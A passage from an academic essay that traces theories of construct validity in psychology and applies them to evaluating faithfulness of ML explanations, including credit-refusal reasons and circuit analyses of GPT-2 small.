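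More fundamentally, psychology had few real laws to build networks from. Cronbach and Meehl admitted this, writing that psychologists wouldn't know precisely what anxiety is until they knew all the laws involving it. They also said that changing the network to fit new observations amounts to redefining the construct. Their account therefore has a version of operationism's problem. If each new law about anxiety changes what "anxiety" means, it is unclear when two researchers with different theories are still disagreeing about the same thing. A network tolerates change better than a single procedure, because researchers can revise one connection and keep most of the others, but Cronbach and Meehl don't say how much can change before the construct is a new one.

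### Separating the trait from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, offered a check that needs much less theory. They argued that every score reflects both a trait and a method. A teacher's rating of a child's honesty, for example, depends partly on the child's honesty and partly on how that teacher fills in rating forms. Researchers who measure only one trait by one method cannot separate the two influences. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

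The matrix below comes from a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed. Schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and took a word-association test meant to measure both traits. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely repeated measurements of the same trait by the same method agree.

| | Courtesy, peer rating | Honesty, peer rating | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
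|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peer rating | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peer rating | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

If the scores followed the traits, the two measures of courtesy should agree well, but their correlation is only 0.13. The peer ratings of courtesy and honesty, which are supposed to be different traits, correlate 0.74. Classmates who call a child courteous are very likely to call the child honest too, but their courtesy ratings are almost no help in predicting the child's courtesy score on the word test.

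Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, and these data do badly on them:

1. Two methods of measuring one trait should correlate substantially. Here the values are 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty.
2. Those values should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Both are below 0.14, the correlation between peer-rated honesty and courtesy on the word test.
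3. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Those are 0.74 and 0.27.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods researchers use. Checking this requires more than two traits.

The word test's low reliability explains only part of the failure. If measurement errors are independent, as is usually assumed, two measures with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28 can correlate at most √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48, even if they measure the same trait. The observed correlation of 0.13 is far below that limit.

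The first requirement concerns convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity. Discriminant validity matters because a test can correlate too highly with tests of something else. In a 1936 study, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. There was little sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

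Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found in the literature looked poor. One of the better ones came from ratings of trainee clinical psychologists. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of how assertive they were, but slightly more, 0.48, with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were.

What counts as a method depends on the purpose of the test. A habit of agreeing with every statement is a nuisance in a questionnaire about politics, but it is the trait that a psychologist studying acquiescence wants to measure. Discriminant validation is also never complete, because researchers can show that a measure differs from some other traits but not from all of them.

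Campbell and Fiske presented their approach as a form of operationism with several operations per concept, and openly rejected Bridgman's rule that each set of operations is a separate concept. *Operationism again* objects that this abandons operationism, since two procedures can converge on a concept only if the concept is distinct from both. The objection is right about the philosophy, but it doesn't undermine the matrix, because Campbell and Fiske already assumed that a researcher starts with an informal idea of the trait and used the matrix to check whether anything in the data corresponds to it.

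When two methods disagree, the matrix doesn't show why. Both methods may be bad, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because two methods may share an unnoticed bias. Still, the matrix exposes a failure that a single correlation would hide. Marsh and colleagues (2026), who propose an extended version, report that researchers still cite the original widely.

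### Validity as one judgement about interpretation and use

By the 1980s, test manuals commonly listed several kinds of validity, as if a developer could choose whichever kind the test happened to have. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued against this in *Validity*, a long handbook chapter from 1989. His argument has three main premises:

1. A score means nothing until someone interprets it, so the thing that people validate is an interpretation, not a test.
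2. Evidence about a test's content, its correlations and its success at prediction all bears on what the score means. These are therefore sources of evidence for one conclusion, not separate kinds of validity.
3. People use scores to make decisions, such as whom to admit to a university. Justifying a decision requires evidence that the score is relevant to it, and also attention to the values behind it and the effects it has.

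Messick concluded that validity is a single overall judgement, always a matter of degree, about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation and the use of scores. Cronbach and Meehl had already accepted much of the idea that validity is a single judgement. Messick's emphasis on the use of scores was new and proved the most controversial part of his view.

Messick described two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. A test may leave out part of the construct, as when a mathematics exam contains only algebra. Or something irrelevant may affect the scores, as when long written questions make the exam harder for slow readers.

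James Popham, an educational researcher, replied in 1997 that the consequences of testing matter greatly but don't belong in the definition of validity. Suppose an employer uses an accurate thermometer to decide who deserves sick pay, and treats people unfairly as a result. The readings are still accurate. If we call them invalid, we lose a useful word for a factual question without strengthening the moral argument against the employer.

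Messick's own account contains a partial answer. He held that bad consequences count against validity when they result from a flaw in the measurement. If an exam keeps capable mathematicians out of university, an investigation may reveal that the exam partly measures reading speed, which should not affect the scores. This is a good reason to study consequences, but only as evidence about what the scores mean. It does not settle whether a university should use an accurate exam at all, and Popham's reason for keeping that question separate still stands.

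### Validity as an explicit argument

A single judgement that includes all relevant evidence is hard to make, because researchers can always collect more and have no rule for when to stop. Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, addressed this in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) by asking test developers to write down the chain of inferences from a person's performance to the decision about that person.

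| Inference | From | To | An assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | What the learner did | A mark | The examiner applied the rules correctly |
| Generalisation | This mark | The likely average over other days, routes and examiners | One drive is a fair sample |
| Extrapolation | Performance on tests | Everyday driving | People drive alone much as they do beside an examiner |
| Decision | Expected everyday driving | A licence | The pass mark separates safe drivers from dangerous ones well enough |

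For Kane, every interpretation or use of a score depends on such inferences, and each inference rests on assumptions. If one essential assumption fails, the conclusion is unsupported, however strong the evidence for the others. Validating a score therefore means stating the assumptions and testing the doubtful ones. More ambitious claims need more evidence. Claiming that someone drove well on Tuesday relies only on the first row of the table, while granting a licence relies on all four.

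Kane's account makes validation manageable, and it doesn't require a nomological network for every test. But it ties validity to the available evidence, and Denny Borsboom and Keith Markus objected in 2013 that a well-supported interpretation can be false. Eighteenth-century chemists had respectable evidence for phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and they interpreted some measurements as amounts of it. On Kane's account, that interpretation seems to have been valid at the time, although nobody could have measured phlogiston, because it doesn't exist.

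Kane accepted that validity can change as evidence accumulates. A defender of his view can add that nobody compares an interpretation with the truth directly, so a standard that ignores evidence gives test users nothing to act on. By that reasoning, the chemists were justified in trusting their measurements, but this doesn't make the measurements right. Using "validity" to mean both "reasonable to believe" and "true" makes that difference hard to state.

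Developers may also defend a modest claim while others use the score to support a bolder one. Kane's approach guards against this only if the written argument covers how people actually interpret and use the score.

### Validity as causation

*Measuring the Mind* (2005), a book by Borsboom, remarks that the validity of the theorists seems "strangely divorced" from what working researchers mean by the word. A researcher who asks whether a test is valid usually wants to know whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity in a way that answers this question directly. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if

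- the attribute exists, and
- differences in the attribute cause differences in the test results.

The first condition assumes that nobody can measure something that doesn't exist. The second assumes that measuring requires more than correlation. Taller people tend to weigh more, so readings on a bathroom scale correlate with height, but the scale measures weight because weight is what moves it.

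A third premise separates the meaning of validity from the evidence for it. In an earlier paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had distinguished what it means for a test to be valid from how we can know or investigate this and when we should use the scores. On the causal view, phlogiston measurements were never valid, however good the evidence for them looked. Researchers should spend less effort collecting correlations and more explaining how the attribute leads people to answer as they do.

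The three positions disagree about what can be valid, which is easiest to see in particular cases.

| Case | Messick | Kane | Borsboom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston measurements in the eighteenth century | The evidence then supported the interpretation | The argument then looked sound | Not valid, because phlogiston doesn't exist |
| An accurate mathematics test used to select poets | The interpretation has support, but the use doesn't | The argument fails where it moves from mathematics to poetry | A valid test of mathematics, used foolishly |

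The causal definition has trouble with attributes that may not be causes. Researchers often measure socioeconomic status by combining income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases someone's socioeconomic status, but the higher status didn't cause the pay rise. The score summarizes the three components and doesn't measure something that causes them, so it can't meet the second condition. If many psychological constructs are like this, the definition would rule out many useful tests.

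The definition's defenders can accept this result. A combined score may be excellent for predicting health or planning public services, and "index" describes it accurately. The word "measure" would then imply that something exists to be measured. This reply is consistent, but psychologists rarely know whether anxiety or intelligence causes test responses or only summarizes them, and the definition makes that question clear without making it easier to answer.

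The definition is also permissive. Mathematical skill and reading speed may both cause differences in exam scores, so the same exam could be a valid test of either. Borsboom and colleagues can treat the amount of unwanted influence as a matter of the test's quality rather than its validity, but someone choosing an exam would still need to know that amount.

### Validation in practice

The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron examined research on well-being in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016). They considered the logic of construct validation defensible because it balances theory against many kinds of evidence, but they complained that researchers in this field avoid the theory. The researchers check that a questionnaire's items correlate with one another and with other questionnaires, and neglect what philosophers have written about what well-being is.

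For example, scores on a life satisfaction questionnaire might be stable and correlate as expected with health, income and friends' ratings. But according to some theories of well-being, a person can be satisfied with a life that is going badly, perhaps because they have learned to expect very little. If one of these theories is right, satisfaction isn't the same as well-being, and checking the questionnaire against other measures of satisfaction won't reveal the difference.

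The items in a well-being questionnaire favour one account of well-being over others, even if researchers leave theory out because philosophers don't agree on one. Readers can't discuss the choice of account unless someone states it.

Other critics think psychologists neglect the quantitative side too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Borsboom (2006) found that psychologists rarely use formal models of how an attribute produces test scores, although specialists had developed such models over the previous century. These complaints are compatible with Alexandrova and Haybron's, because researchers can calculate many correlations without testing a precise model or asking what their construct is.

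Sometimes readers can't tell what a study measured. In *Measurement Schmeasurement* (2020), Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried use the term "questionable measurement practices" for measurement decisions, including unreported ones, that cast doubt on a study's conclusions. Researchers may report that they measured depression without saying which questionnaire they used, which items they dropped or how they combined the answers.

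There can be many such choices. In one laboratory task for measuring aggression, participants set the volume and duration of unpleasant noises that they believe an opponent will hear. The psychologist Malte Elson found more than 150 ways of turning the results into a score across 130 publications. Some researchers used only the volume, others multiplied it by the duration, and others counted only the first noise or only the loudest ones.

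Unreported choices also make chance findings more likely. Suppose a researcher can choose between three sets of items, two ways of adding them up and two cut-offs, which gives 12 possible scores. If there is no real effect, each score has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If the 12 results were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

In practice the scores overlap, so the chance is below 46% but still above 5%. A reader who sees only the successful score can't correct for the other eleven.

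Flake and Fried ask researchers to define their construct, explain why they chose their measure, identify it and describe how they scored it. They also ask researchers to report and justify any changes to the measure, and to say whether they created it for the study. Flake and Fried don't claim that these steps make a measure valid. A fully described questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing, but the description lets other people see which version the evidence supports and test that version against another.

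## How to justify a specification, and why to fix it first

Two faithfulness scores may rank the same explanations in opposite orders because they express rival concepts of faithfulness, because they make a shared concept precise in different ways, or because they are imperfect indicators of the same quantity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that most disagreement is of the second kind, in which faithfulness is a single but incomplete requirement that each score completes differently. If they are right, researchers have to show that a specification suits its use, because there is no one correct score that would settle the disagreement.

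Their argument concerns explanations of single outputs in terms of the input, not circuits. An attribution scores the importance of each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, while a rationale only selects a set of important features.

### Three scores that reverse one another

Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there are two explanations that the criteria rank in strictly opposite orders. They prove this for every pair of these three criteria:

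- Infidelity treats an attribution as a prediction of how far the model's score will fall when the input changes. It is the mean squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when the model sees only the rationale. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the rationale is missing from the input. Higher is better.

The example has four features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The two features with the highest attributions form the rationale.

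| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one criterion. The top one predicts every single-feature change exactly, but its rationale is the least sufficient, because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Feature 1 has a large effect only in combination with other features.

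The definition requires only one reversal, and Shanklin and colleagues invented this model to produce it. The proof therefore shows that the criteria aren't interchangeable, but not how often they conflict in practice.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write each criterion in the same form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

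Faith(e; x, s) = A_{ω∼ν} [ℓ(ω; s)]

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. Each comparison ω, drawn from the distribution ν, gives a changed input x′. The assessment ℓ records how well the model's response to that change fits the explanation. The aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number.

For sufficiency, the only comparison is with an input x′ that contains just the rationale, and the assessment is s(x′) − s(x). For infidelity, the comparisons are random changes to the input, the assessment is minus the squared error of the attribution's prediction, and A is the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

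They also forbid using further model scores to select the comparisons. This prevents an evaluator from keeping only the changes that turn out well. The rule still allows worst-case tests, because A can be the minimum over all the comparisons.

### Testing the argument for one incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues support their view with three arguments:

1. All eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and changed inputs. They share a standard of accuracy, so they don't express rival concepts.
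2. The rewritten criteria reproduce the original rankings exactly. The criteria therefore define different quantities, and aren't better and worse estimates of one quantity.
3. Accuracy requires a definite claim, and an explanation doesn't state one. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on its features, or that those features are enough to support it. A general demand for accuracy can't decide between these readings.

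The first argument is partly circular. The functional admits only criteria that use the model's scores on inputs, so they all must share that standard. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival concept, under which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, but the functional admits no criterion of that kind. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

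The second argument doesn't rule out imperfect indicators either. A mercury thermometer relies on the volume of a liquid and an electronic one on electrical resistance, but both indicate temperature. Two criteria could likewise compute different things even though their designers intended both as signs of the same underlying property.

The third argument is much better, because it doesn't depend on the functional. It also has a precedent in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in research on language processing and identified three assumptions behind the tests in use. One was that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two programs for checking whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s are a counterexample, since they always give the same output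 but take different steps.

In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the classifier provably saw nothing else. But the selecting component could decide the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for example by choosing words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for the other. On film reviews, a separate program that saw only the positions of the selected words guessed one system's decisions 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the classifier used such a code, but it shows that an explanation can meet the formal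 requirement and still fail to support the natural reading, that the meaning of those words led to the decision.

Circuits give rise to all three kinds of disagreement.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rival concepts | Whether a circuit is faithful if it gets the model's answers by using a head in a way the intact model doesn't | An argument about what a circuit explanation should tell us |
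| One incomplete requirement | Whether the edge that carries positions belongs to the circuit in the X-Proportion model | Deciding whether working out positions is part of the task |
| Imperfect indicators | Whether an edge's importance, estimated from a few prompts, is above the cutoff | More prompts |

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured how consistent such scores are for saliency maps, which are attributions for the pixels of an image. Using a real but now old image classifier, they compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. In their analogy with psychological testing, the network is the person taking the tests, each saliency method is a test, each image is a rater administering the tests, and the faithfulness metric does the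 scoring.

One check was whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order for every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

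Different metrics also gave inconsistent results. One metric replaces pixels in order from most to least relevant, according to the saliency method, and gives a better score the faster the classifier's confidence falls. Its correlation with a metric that replaces pixels one at a time was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the saliency method. A third metric replaces the least relevant pixels first and gives a better score the more slowly confidence falls. The edge detector was among the best methods on that metric, probably because it marks plain areas as irrelevant, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average also changed how the metrics ranked the methods.

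These tests can reveal inconsistency but can't identify its source. A low alpha may mean that the metric is noisy or that some methods work better on some images. Weak correlations between metrics would be a defect if the metrics measured the same thing, as Campbell and Fiske assumed of two measures of one trait, but are unsurprising if the metrics test different claims. Tomsett and colleagues caution that their results illustrate what can happen and don't establish how metrics behave in general. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how classifiers are trained. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the reliability tests, points out that more consistent rankings wouldn't by themselves make a metric valid.

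### What a version for circuits would add

The functional of Shanklin and colleagues leaves the model fixed and changes only its input, so it doesn't cover circuit tests, which intervene inside the model. It also assesses an explanation of one output, whereas most circuit claims cover many prompts. A version for circuits could take this form:

Faith(C) = A_{(x, i)∼ν} [ℓ(π(C_i(x)), π(R_i(x)))]

C_i(x) is the circuit's output on prompt x after intervention i, and R_i(x) is the reference's output after the matching intervention. The projection π keeps the part of the output the claim is about. The domain and interventions are in ν, the ablation is part of the definition of C, and ℓ is the equivalence notion. If the reference is a list of correct answers, the only possible i is no intervention.

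Claims about algorithms require one more choice, the set of permitted maps between the network and the algorithm, because an unrestricted map can match a network to almost any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes such a choice in a more general framework, in which an explanation task consists of a distribution over questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The questions can include what the network would output if an activation had a different value.

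When several explanations pass, that framework also suggests restricting the admissible explanations if the questions concern only what one can predict from the network's behaviour or activations. If several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour, researchers need more varied interventions.

### Reasons for a loan refusal

Shanklin and colleagues name three kinds of reasons for choosing a specification: what the explanation is about, which rules govern it, and what purpose it serves. They apply these to the notices US lenders must send when refusing credit.

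Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, a notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can choose among various methods of selecting the reasons.

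In one method, Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would accept (*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, 2022). They use baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. To calculate these values, they switch the factors from one applicant's values to the other's, one at a time, and average each factor's effect over all possible orders. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

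The shares always add up to the difference, so Nair and colleagues are right about the arithmetic when they say that any reference applicant will work with their method. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact division doesn't show that the reference was appropriate. If the reference applicant has an outstanding record, the notice may list shortcomings that didn't prevent approval.

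Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the line between acceptance and refusal. This fits the purpose of the notice, which explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them and should help the applicant see where they fell short. The CFPB's two example methods give weaker support. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rule permits a reference near the line without requiring it.

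The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each on their own. Baseline Shapley values assign 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

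Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't always better. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions, and that anyone who uses Shapley values here needs a further argument for them.

Circuit researchers face both choices. A corrupted prompt corresponds to the reference applicant. Two heads that work only together resemble the short history and high credit use, while a head and its backup resemble the two factors that can each trigger the penalty. The purpose of a circuit claim can likewise justify choosing one corrupted prompt over another without settling how to divide credit between heads.

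### The argument for choosing first

A researcher who chooses the specification after seeing the results can make a claim true of almost any circuit by comparing only one candidate token, keeping only the prompts on which the circuit succeeds, or allowing an unrestricted map.

The choice of when to fix the specification affects what readers can infer from a claim, but not whether the claim is true. If a circuit picks the right quote on 1,280 listed prompts, that is true no matter when the researcher wrote the list. But readers usually take such a result as evidence that the circuit would have passed other reasonable tests, and they can't conclude that if the researcher chose the test because the circuit passed it.

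Readers are less likely to notice a choice between several respectable settings than a test with one candidate token. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices can matter. The study ran circuit searches for IOI in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, output measure, size threshold, prompt variant and random sample. Each option came from a published implementation. A fixed program turned every circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

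Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour depended on a large circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it depended on a small circuit in the late layers. Fixing the output measure reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Comparing circuits of equal size and ignoring size in the statements reduced it to 27.1%.

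The two most common statements contradict each other, as Mahale says, only if they leave out the specification, because two circuits that answer different questions can lie in different layers. The percentages also depend on which options the study included, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four output measures. Although the study covers only one task in one model, it shows that a researcher who tried many settings and reported one could have placed the behaviour in either the early or the late layers, using only published options.

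A specification needs to be justified as well as fixed early, because someone could decide in advance on a poor one, such as comparing only one token. Lin and Liu propose that authors state their assumptions, but this doesn't ensure that the assumptions were fixed early, since authors can openly state assumptions they chose last.

### The need to explore

The main objection to fixing a specification first is that researchers often can't tell which question is sensible until they have studied the model. Nobody could have planned a test of backup heads before learning that GPT-2 has them. A fixed plan can also commit researchers to a mistake. Mahale planned to use seven search objectives, but one of them crashed in all 220 of its runs.

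Researchers can still make discoveries when they plan an analysis in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical pass marks before the analysis so that no one could quietly weaken a claim after it failed. Several of its most useful results came from failures. For example, a common shortcut for estimating the effect of a patch ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

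A good compromise is to explore freely on one set of prompts, then write down the claim and test it on another. This is much easier for circuit researchers than for psychologists, who have to recruit new participants, because a program can generate thousands of new IOI sentences in seconds. Once a test has influenced a later choice, its prompts belong to the exploratory set. Somani treated them this way in the quote-closing study.

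The new set has to vary whatever the claim generalises over. New names in old templates can support a claim about those templates, but a claim about other sentence forms requires many new templates. A circuit that succeeds on all five templates in a random sample could still plausibly fail on up to 45% of the templates the sample was drawn from. Getting that figure below 5% takes 59 templates without a failure.

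Plans sometimes have to change, and a dated record lets readers judge the change. Mahale logged each departure from the plan and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Somani had planned to require that each of the two program heads be necessary on its own. When one turned out to be removable, Somani replaced the requirement and disclosed the change, so readers can decide whether the new requirement is reasonable or just easier to meet.

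### A specification for IOI, for two purposes

Suppose one researcher wants to predict which name GPT-2 small will choose, including when it will be wrong. Another wants to weaken the model's ability to choose the right name by cutting attention heads, and needs to know what each cut will do. Both study a circuit of 26 attention heads and leave the MLPs intact, so their claims are only about heads. The numbers in the table are examples, and each researcher should set them before the test.

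| Slot | Predicting choices and mistakes | Predicting the effect of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Output projection | Which of the two names has the higher logit | The logit difference between the names |
| Domain | Sentences from 60 new templates, with both name orders equally common, including those GPT-2 gets wrong | The same sentences, but only those GPT-2 gets right |
| Ablation | For heads outside the circuit, the mean over 100 three-name sentences from the same template | The same mean outside the circuit, and zero for the heads cut |
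| Reference | The full model | The full model with the same heads cut |
| Equivalence notion | The same name | Average logit differences within 0.5 of each other after each cut |
| Aggregation rule | At least 99% agreement where GPT-2 is right and at least 90% where it is wrong | Every cut must pass |

To predict the model's choices, only the ranking of the two names matters. The circuit has to be compared with the model, since the purpose includes predicting the model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly advise against using correct answers to judge faithfulness, since an explanation should cover wrong predictions too. Using the mean over three-name sentences leaves the choice between the names to the circuit. The number of sentences needs to be set in advance because it affects the score.

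A single rate of agreement would be almost useless here. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, so a rule that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.3% of the time while missing every mistake. The researcher therefore needs a separate pass mark for the sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong. If it makes mistakes at the same rate on the new templates, collecting 300 mistakes will take about 43,000 sentences.

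The logit difference is more useful than the chosen name for predicting the effects of cutting heads, because a cut can greatly reduce the right name's lead without reversing it. The test leaves out sentences that GPT-2 gets wrong because there is no correct choice to weaken. It sets the output of the cut heads to zero because the planned edit will delete those heads. If the edit would instead replace their output with an average, the test should do the same.

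The list of cuts could include all 2,951 sets of one, two or three heads from the circuit, and each of the other 118 heads alone. Sets of heads matter because a backup head may hide the effect of cutting just one. Cutting the heads outside the circuit tests whether the circuit leaves out an important one. Every cut has to pass because the researcher will eventually make one particular cut, and a good average wouldn't help if the prediction for that cut were wrong. This claim doesn't cover damage to GPT-2's other abilities, which would need a separate test on ordinary text.

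Wang and colleagues' circuit would probably fail the claim about cuts. Its gap is 0.46 with nothing removed, just inside the limit of 0.5, but they found a gap of 3.09 with a greedy search. That search used mean ablation, though, and may have removed more than three heads. We don't know how the circuit behaves on sentences where GPT-2 makes mistakes, because the 87% score averages over all sentences.
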